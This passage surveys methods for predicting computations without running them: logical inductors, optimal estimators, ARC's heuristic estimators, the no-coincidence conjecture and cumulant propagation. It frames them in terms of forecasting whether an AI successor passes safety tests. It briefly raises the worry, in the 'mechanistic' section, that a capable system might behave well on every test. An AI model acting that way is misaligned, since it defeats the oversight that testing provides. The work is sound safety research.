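The choice of sentence n for day n is arbitrary. The sentences numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on also form an efficiently generated sequence, so the credence on day n in sentence n² tends to 1.

Many sequences mix true and false sentences with no pattern that a fast program could find. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time program can select using the market's prices so far. If the theory can also prove or refute each sentence, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to extremely late digits of pi, whose positions grow according to the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any power or exponential. If no such program can predict these digits, the credence that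 the nth of them is a 7 tends to 10 percent, but nobody has proved that they are unpredictable in this sense.

Even ideal credences can have a poor track record for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where the parity of one distant digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true. If nobody can predict the digits, a credence of one half is right for every sentence. But each block, once complete, makes up about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so at that point nearly all of them are true or nearly all are false. In general, the theory guarantees only that the average gap between credence and truth returns close to zero infinitely often. The gap converges to zero if a polynomial-time program can compute whether each sentence is true before the market assigns a probability to the next.

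Predicting a computation's behavior without running it includes predicting whether it will halt, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Logical inductors can still predict halting well for sequences of programs that follow a pattern. If every program in an efficiently generated sequence halts, the credence on day n that program n halts tends to 1, however long the programs run. If the theory proves that none of them halts, that credence tends to 0. The hardest case is a sequence of programs that never halt although the theory cannot prove it. For any one of these programs, the credence that it halts never falls all the way to 0. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the credence on day n that program n halts within f(n) steps tends to 0.

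The algorithm is itself a program, so sentences can refer to its own prices. If a sequence of sentences describes the market's credences on the same day, such as "the credence in φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", the credence in these sentences tends to 1 where they are true and to 0 where they are false, except when the credence they describe is almost exactly on a boundary. This exception lets the market avoid a paradox. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders buy. If it is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and traders sell. Traders can respond only continuously to prices, so buying and selling balance at some price near 80 cents. The price tends to 80 cents, and becomes so close that no efficient trader can determine which side it is on.

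Other theorems relate today's credences to later ones. Let f(n) be a later day whose number is quick to calculate. The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the market's day-n expectation of its credence in φₙ on day f(n) tends to zero. So if the market could predict that a credence will rise, the credence would already have risen. Garrabrant and colleagues call a related theorem self-trust. Roughly, given that the credence in φₙ on day f(n) will be above p, the day-n credence in φₙ is at least p, with an error that vanishes as n grows. This does not show that the later credence will be accurate on any particular question. It also applies only to the same algorithm after more days of computing, so it does not cover a successor, which is a different program.

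### No date and no error bound

All of these guarantees describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they don't constrain the prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its prices on day 23 to zero, or replaces its prices on the first billion days. This is because a trader could make a great deal of money in that time, but not an unlimited amount.

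One might hope to calculate how long to wait before the credences become reliable, but this is impossible in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin ε and return a date after which the credence stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. We could then use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable:

1. Search for a proof of the sentence, and stop if one turns up.
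2. Meanwhile, keep computing the market's credences for the sentence and compare them with the promised dates for smaller and smaller margins.
3. If a credence is too low after its date, conclude that the sentence is not provable.

The search always ends, because a logical inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe all computations, so no program can calculate the waiting times. This holds for every logical inductor. The argument does not rule out a computable waiting time for a narrower class of sentences, such as statements about programs with a known time limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not provide one.

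They do not give a running time for their own algorithm either, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. The running time is clearly enormous, because the search they describe tests each set of prices against every relevant labelling of the sentences in that day's orders, and 100 independent sentences have about 10³⁰ labellings.

The limit on a trader's profits shows how weak the guarantee is at any realistic date. The copy of the 40th trader with a budget of $1 can gain almost 3 × 2⁴¹ dollars, or about 6.6 trillion. If it makes 10 cents from each market error, the limit allows about 66 trillion errors, which could occur at any time. Most traders come much later in the list. If the list orders programs by length, a trader whose program is 40 bits long could be about the trillionth, and it would not join the market until day one trillion. A simpler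 trader might exploit the same pattern sooner, but that isn't guaranteed.

The algorithm also gives users no way to direct its effort toward a single question, such as what one particular program will output. And it offers little explanation for the credences it assigns, since Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the way it updates them is not very transparent.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a series of observations by its simplicity. No computer can do this, but practical methods that combine many simple predictors use a similar idea. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a market of very simple traders in a narrow subject, with prices found by approximate methods, might work well, but they had not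 tested this as of 2016.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies two gaps in the theory. The theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computing a given task needs. According to the survey, closing such gaps could let researchers skip machine learning experiments whose results the theory already predicts.

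### The best average error over many questions

A different approach aims for the best possible accuracy on one type of question rather than covering every statement. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet about a licence plate. A friend sees the number 7614829 and offers 10-to-1 odds that it is not prime. About one in 16 numbers of that size is prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75, to nearly 24 percent (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22). Breaking even requires only about 9 percent, so the bet is worth taking, even though it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

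Losing does not make 24 percent a bad estimate, because the estimate should be judged over many plates. Kosoy's definition does this by assuming a probability distribution over questions of each size k. Let f be the correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let P be a polynomial-time program that returns a credence. P is an optimal estimator if every rival polynomial-time program Q satisfies

average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(k),

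where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. No efficient method can then do noticeably better on average once k is large.

This guarantee is relative, so the error can still be large. Cryptographers generally assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If so, a constant credence of one half is optimal for some yes-or-no problems. Under suitable conditions, optimal estimators also behave like ordinary probabilities in that they are calibrated and their credences in two mutually exclusive claims add up to the credence that one or the other is true. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, so the problem largely determines the right credences.

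Such estimators do not always exist. For a particular definition of a small error term, Kosoy constructs one whenever a program can efficiently generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. For example, a program can multiply two primes to generate a question about the product's factors. The estimator generates a batch of solved questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error to answer the question it was given.

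The definition fails when there is only one question of each size. If one rival always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", then at each size one of them has no error, so an optimal estimator must be almost perfect, with an error of at most ε(k) at every size. If the questions are too hard for that, no optimal estimator exists, and a sensible credence of one half does not qualify. A line of successors is a problem of this kind, because it has one system per generation and one question about each.

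### Learning from repeated decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for decisions instead of credences. An agent faces a series of choices, and each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives the actual reward. It has a set of hypotheses to consider, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of the agent:

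- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The paper's example is another bet on pi. In round t the agent can take a known amount between 0 and 1, or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that amount. Because it never falls short, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the known amount. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis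 pay one half on average, which is more than it promises, so the agent's estimates must also approach at least one half. The agent must then earn what it estimates, which it can do only by betting almost always when the known amount is below one half and almost never when it is above.

In the long run, an agent that meets this standard does at least as well as an option that guarantees a given reward or pays out randomly with a given average. But the agent need not start with even odds on the digits. Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory can determine the odds for a bet on a single open question such as Goldbach's conjecture, an old claim about sums of primes.

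This standard suits repeated, low-stakes decisions. It has a drawback for dangerous systems, because the agent can test a hypothesis only by following its recommendation. If a hypothesis recommends running the successor and predicts a good result, the agent must run the successor to test it, which is what people wanted to avoid.

### One successor on one date

Suppose developers have built a successor and want to know whether it will pass a safety test. The successor's code and weights, the test input and any random seed determine the result, so a single logical sentence can state that it passes. If the successor does not exist yet, the sentence can describe the program and data that would produce it, and the computation they want to avoid running then includes its training. Suppose also that the developers have a logical inductor and must decide on day 1,000.

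The criterion allows any credence from 0 to 1 on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm would assign exactly 0 if none of the first 1,000 traders bought or sold shares in the sentence, and that 0 would not be evidence about the successor.

The developers get a guarantee only if they treat the sentence as part of a sequence, and it could belong to several. One sequence could cover many tests of the same successor, and another could cover many systems taking the same test. If the successor passes 90 percent of its tests but only 60 percent of similar systems pass this test, the two sequences suggest different credences. A logical inductor eventually accounts for every such pattern that a polynomial-time trader could exploit, but the theory does not specify how it should weigh the patterns on day 1,000.

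A long sequence of tests of one successor has a further problem. Each test takes roughly the same time to run, while the traders' time limits keep growing, so eventually a trader can run the successor on each test and buy shares in the right answers. The credences then become accurate, but only because a trader has run the successor.

The theorems are more useful for an infinite sequence of systems, each taking longer to run than the last. If the results follow a pattern that a fast program can find, the market's credences will eventually reflect it before anyone runs the latest system. But the developers have perhaps ten earlier systems to learn from, and the theorems would still hold if the market were wrong about the first million.

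On a single date, developers can use the traders' reasoning to check their own credences for consistency. A trader could profit if the developers' credences in "the successor passes" and "the successor fails" did not add up to 1, or if they gave the successor a lower chance of passing an easier test than a harder one, when passing the harder test guarantees passing the easier one. These checks take almost no effort and do not require running the successor. They rule out inconsistent forecasts, but a 70 percent chance of passing and a 30 percent chance are both consistent. To choose between them, developers need evidence about the successor or similar systems.

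## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

A program's structure is one source of evidence about its output. Programmers often work out roughly what code will return without running it, by following the steps and guessing where they can't calculate. A logical inductor has no rule for recognising good arguments of this kind, and could learn to rely on them only after many had led to good predictions. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a program that could evaluate these arguments directly, much as a proof checker checks proofs.

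### Estimates that a new argument can change

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ about Y, and returns a best guess, G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). If there are no arguments, it returns a default guess. A person or another program supplies the arguments, and their quality limits the quality of the guess.

Like a heuristic estimator, a proof checker takes a claim and an argument, but it gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, and no later argument can overturn that proof. A heuristic argument is usually much easier to find than a proof because it doesn't have to rule out every relation that nobody has thought of, but the next argument may change the answer. The estimator therefore has to combine a set of arguments, such as Alice's reason to think Y is large and Bob's reason to think it is small.

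Where nobody has pointed out a relation between two quantities, the estimator falls back on the presumption of independence and estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages. A small circuit shows how this works:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and AND returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. How likely is the circuit to return 1?

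1. Each bracket returns 1 with probability 1/4.
2. If the brackets are unrelated, both return 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
3. Someone points out that x₂ appears in both brackets. Whenever the first bracket returns 1, x₂ is 1, so the second bracket needs only x₃ to be 1, which has probability 1/2.
4. The new estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

This is exactly right, since only one of the eight possible combinations of input values makes the circuit return 1. Trying all eight would have been just as easy here. A circuit with 300 inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but pointing out a shared input takes no longer than it does here.

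The same reasoning predicts how many pairs of primes differ by 2. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,200 below a million. But if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30 percent, to 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are prime more often.

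The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the uncorrected estimate for such pairs is also N/(ln N)², which implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. That probability accounts for random variation within the model, but not for the possibility that the model leaves out a relation like this one.

Sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in estimators that work by deduction. Suppose Y is the sum of a function over 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the current estimate is 5 per input, and computing the function on 1,000 random inputs gives 7 every time. Sampling would then give an estimate of about 7 for each of the other inputs too. A deductive estimator adds 2 for each input checked, or 2,000 in total, and leaves the rest at 5 until someone finds a reason in the function's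 definition to change them. Deductive estimators therefore make poor use of test runs, but for many circuits a short argument is enough to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², which would take about 2²⁵⁶ random runs by sampling.

### What an estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues list six requirements:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y), given the same arguments.
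- Anyone with a proof that Y is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or relates two quantities.

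In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six. Simple candidates fail. One takes the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else can be proved about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 1. But the proven bounds on each product are 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2, and the estimates add up to 2.

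Eric Neyman later found an algorithm for circuits that respects proofs and produces estimates that add up correctly. However, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that uninformative arguments change its estimates, and they still regarded the search for a reasonable estimator as an open problem.

No estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will improve its estimate, so the list does not require this. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. The true values are 1, −1 and −1, so the sum is −1. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate from 0 to 1, which is further from the true sum. Someone could deliberately bias the estimate of a long sum by submitting only its positive terms.

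### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

The six requirements don't specify how to combine arguments that support different estimates. The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that the next argument would raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the long run.

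One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is the true sum. Although the estimate fell by 12 overall, there was never a reason to expect the next proof to lower it.

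Christiano and colleagues state the principle formally in two ways. The simpler is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Given only the first digit, then, the best guess at what the estimate will be after the second digit is still 90.5. The other condition, error orthogonality, also compares different quantities. It requires that

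G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π. Suppose the estimate of X tended to be high whenever the estimate of Y was too low. Adding some multiple of the first to the second would then give a better estimate of Y, so the estimator should have done so already.

Both conditions are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that returns G(Y | Π′) whenever someone asks for an estimate of G(Y | Π) given Π′, without improving any other estimate. The conditions also help little with simple cases, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's own code.

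### Why accuracy on average was not enough

Christiano and colleagues then tried to avoid the self-reference by averaging over a known distribution of problems. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0.

With X = 1, this means the estimator's errors average out to zero. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2 rather than 0, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ corrects it. More generally, linear regression can combine several predictors into an estimate that is accurate with respect to all of them, if one can calculate the correlations between them.

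That calculation can be infeasible even for a simple problem. Take n variables that jointly follow a bell-curve distribution with mean zero, and estimate the average of their product. The exact answer comes from splitting the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiplying the covariances of the pairs, and adding up the results. For four variables it is

σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃,

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first two. For 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms. A cheap predictor adds up only some of them. To merge two such predictors by regression, one has to know how many terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues prove that finding this number is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that no other fast method of merging is accurate either. An approximate merge is possible by sampling terms, but it can take exponentially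 long if the predictors are nearly identical.

The other test case was the permanent, which for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The presumption of independence gives three different estimates, depending on where one applies it:

- from the row sums, (a + b)(c + d)/2
- from the column sums, (a + c)(b + d)/2
- from the sum of the whole matrix, (a + b + c + d)²/8

For larger matrices with entries drawn at random from a bell curve, regression can accurately merge the row, column and whole-matrix estimates of the permanent. But the merged estimate is sometimes negative even when a one-line proof shows that the permanent can't be, because the matrix has no negative entries. One example is a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s. A more natural merge for matrices without negative entries multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the whole-matrix estimate.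 The result is never negative, but its errors don't average out to zero over any natural distribution that Christiano and colleagues know of.

They concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalise the principle. Their most general complaint was that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, which would be a serious problem for anyone estimating the output of one particular program. They had no other formalisation that satisfied them.

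### No coincidence without a reason

A method for merging arguments is useful only if there are arguments to find. ARC is confident that they exist because of a principle put forward by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. This would explain why mathematicians believe that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of pi's decimal expansion in the long run. Any bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons Gowers can imagine would have produced an obvious bias within the first million digits.

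The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies the idea to reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits take in 3n bits and return 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A random reversible circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs. Of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, about 2ⁿ should give outputs that do too. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.
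2. If a circuit has such an unlikely property, there is a reason for it.
3. The reason lies in the circuit's structure, and a short text can express it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns final zeros into ones.
4. One fast program can check all such explanations. For every circuit with the property, there is an explanation that the program accepts. For 99 percent of random circuits, there is none.

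ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that such a checking program exists. Mathematicians have good evidence that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles, but the rest relies on Gowers's intuition and on the hope that the reasons are short. The 99 percent figure matters because if the program could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which complexity theorists generally doubt. The weaker version lets the program accept explanations that only make the property plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only those 2n bits then affect whether the output ends in n zeros. They have 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, and we would expect one of these to give an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is about 37 percent.

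ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A refutation might be easier to find. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Refuting one of those would therefore refute the conjecture or the assumption. ARC writes that refuting the conjecture might lead it to change its research direction.

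### Random networks in place of random circuits

ARC is ultimately interested in neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose wide, untrained networks with random weights as a more relevant setting for testing the idea. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they work out when a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, which is the first step of the argument, but they do not test the conjecture itself.

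The answer depends on the activation function σ, which each unit applies to the number it receives. If two inputs produce values with correlation k at one layer, the correlation at the next layer is a fixed function C(k), and

C(0) = (average of σ)² / (average of σ²),

where the averages are over a standard bell curve. Correlations can die out only if C(0) = 0, which requires σ to average zero. The S-shaped function tanh does. The widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not, and its C(0) is 1/π. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of about 0.32 one layer later, then 0.49, then 0.60, and eventually close to 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output solves the problem.

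Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n output numbers and the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, this should be true of roughly 37 percent of networks, because each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, which gives an average of about one such input per network. The checking program would have to accept all of these networks, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1 percent. The property would be rare if it counted only half of the outputs.

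Independence is also weaker in these networks than in reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that, for networks of practical size, the dependence between outputs shrinks as a power of network size, while for reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially. They are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

### Facts with no short explanation

Some regularities may be brute facts, with no explanation shorter than a check of every case. Gowers concedes that the argument about pi does not rule out that pi "just happens" to contain only finitely many 7s. Some truths certainly have no explanation, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can guess the first k of these digits with a chance much better than 2⁻ᵏ.

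Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied to a similar worry in an online discussion of the conjecture. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about 10 will be true by luck, and those need no explanation. The principle applies only when there are many more coincidences than expected from this count. On this view Chaitin's constant is no exception, because it takes about k bits to write down a guess that has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being right.

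The same counting argument applies to reversible circuits. With n = 20, a typical random circuit in ARC's setup has 8,000 gates and takes at most about 231,000 bits to describe, while the chance of the unlikely property is around 2^(−1,500,000), so no circuit of this size should have the property by chance. With n = 10, a description takes more than 15,000 bits and the chance is about 2^(−1,477), so a vast number of circuits should have the property by chance. The conjecture is therefore plausible only for large circuits.

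A finite computation can always be explained by running it on every input. Christiano and colleagues consider this a very bad explanation, because each step comes out right for no apparent reason. They suggest scoring an argument by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the fact being explained, minus the argument's length. The dispute is therefore about whether short explanations exist, and anyone who wants to avoid running the computation needs a short one.

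History gives ARC some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those leaving a remainder of 1, and mathematicians found a heuristic explanation many decades later. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities now have one. The best candidate they know of for an exception is the consistency of strong systems of axioms. But mathematicians mostly study simple, natural statements, and Gowers limits the principle to these. He considers a statement less natural the more arbitrary constants it contains, and a claim about one large neural network contains billions of them.

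### No general error guarantee

Heuristic estimators so far have no general error guarantee. The six requirements constrain how estimates relate to one another, but they don't limit how far any estimate can be from the true value.

Even an estimate with probability 1 can be wrong. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the presumption of independence predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, with infinitely many in total, but in fact there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. The same method predicts infinitely many solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there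 were none, but Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988. Nobody could have told from the initial estimates alone that the method was wrong about the cubes and right about Euler's conjecture.

A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not fill this gap. It would show that short explanations exist for one property of reversible circuits, and that the checking program is rarely wrong about random circuits. But a trained successor is not a random circuit, and knowing that an explanation exists does not help developers find it. ARC's later work on neural networks has a narrower goal, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, estimates from structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same compute. ARC tests methods such as cumulant propagation against that standard.

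## Estimating a neural network's average output from its weights

Sampling relies on the assumption that the inputs drawn are representative of all the others. ARC wants to derive estimates from the network's weights without this assumption. For wide, shallow networks with random weights, its researchers have found a method that takes far less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and in 2026 a public contest tested how well this method and others work on deeper networks.

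### What "mechanistic" means

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer illustrates the rule by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, and S is the average score.

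If 530 of 1,000 randomly picked numbers have an even count, the 1,000 scores add up to 530 − 470 = 60.

- Sampling divides 60 by 1,000 and puts S at 0.06. Each score has a weight of 1/1,000 because it also stands in for about a million unchecked numbers.
- A mechanistic estimate can start from the assumptions that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's score tells us nothing about another's. Each checked score then replaces that number's expected score of 0 and changes nothing else, so its weight is 1/2³⁰. The estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006.

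If both assumptions hold, S is typically about 0.00003 (1/√(2³⁰)) away from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. A sample of 1,000 numbers typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.03, a thousand times more. But if S were 0.06, sampling would come close, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone supplied a reason to change it.

Mathematicians have long known that the scores average out to zero in the long run. Winer calls the independence assumption unproven but says it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the scores up to N add up to little more than √N, about what unrelated scores would give. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. He released the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026)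 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Under ARC's rule, an estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't draw conclusions from them about the numbers it didn't check. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so if two units' outputs are correlated on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not infer from this that they are correlated in general. ARC wants the rule to be this strict because a highly intelligent system might behave well on every test people devise for it.

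### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that following this rule need not cost any accuracy. The general version, in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), covers networks with any weights, and gives the estimator an explanation of the network's structure. The average-case version concerns networks with random weights, which have no special structure to explain. For every network architecture and every tolerance ε, it holds that some mechanistic estimator meets two conditions:

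- It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random choices of the weights, is at most ε² times the average variance of a single run.

Sampling achieves exactly this with 1/ε² runs.

ARC uses a simple example to give an intuition for how a method could match sampling without generalising from runs. A circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A quick calculation estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, which give a standard error of 0.005. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a difference that large can't be due to chance, so something in the circuit must cause it.

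One possible cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs. An estimator can account for that without running the circuit, as it could for the shared input in the small AND circuit. Another possible cause is that only 10 of the 100 bits affect the output. There are then only 1,024 distinct cases, and 1,024 coin tosses could easily give 49 percent heads. That result needs no further explanation, so the estimator runs the circuit on every case.

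If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it counts each of the other 512 cases as one half. Its expected squared error is then 0.25/2,048, which is only four times smaller than the 0.25/512 from 512 random runs. ARC expects many quantities to depend partly on effectively random values like these, which can only be found by computing them. It therefore conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general, and hopes that they will do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

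Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies, without having the networks play.

### How cumulant propagation works

Wu and colleagues tested the average-case principle on multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer has n units. A unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds the results to get its pre-activation, and then applies an activation function, usually ReLU. The weights are drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the outputs at a similar scale from layer to layer. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard bell curve. The task is to estimate the average of each output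 over all such inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the exactly known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants up to some order K. First-order cumulants are the means of the units, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skew, both within one unit and jointly across two or three. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. A pre-activation is a sum of n terms, so when n is large its distribution is close to a bell curve, and the higher cumulants are small corrections.

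The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every input a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and set all covariances and higher cumulants to 0.
2. Pass the cumulants through the layer's weight matrix W. The means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the activation function from the cumulants before it, and drop the terms that are too small to be worth computing.
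4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then read off the means of the final outputs.

Step 2 adds no error of its own, so the approximations come from step 3. It uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. These are uncorrelated with one another under the unit's bell curve, so cutting the sum off at some degree gives the best approximation of that degree. If two pre-activations follow bell curves and have covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is

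a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …,

where the aₖ are the coefficients of the activation function for one unit and the bₖ those for the other.

For example, suppose two units receive the same two inputs, one with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and the other with weights 1 and 0. Both pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. For ReLU, a₁ and b₁ are both 1/2, so the first term is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The second term adds 0.029, and the full series sums to 0.180. In a wide network, the pre-activations of two different units typically have a covariance on the order of 1/√n. With n = 256 and a covariance of 1/16, the second term is 2 percent of the first, so the first term alone is a close approximation.

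This shortcut fails for a single unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, because C = 1 however wide the network is. The first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances separately, using one-dimensional integrals that have exact formulas for ReLU. When K is odd, they also keep a single total from the next order up, so the K = 1 version tracks the average variance as well as the means. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method no longer performed as well as sampling.

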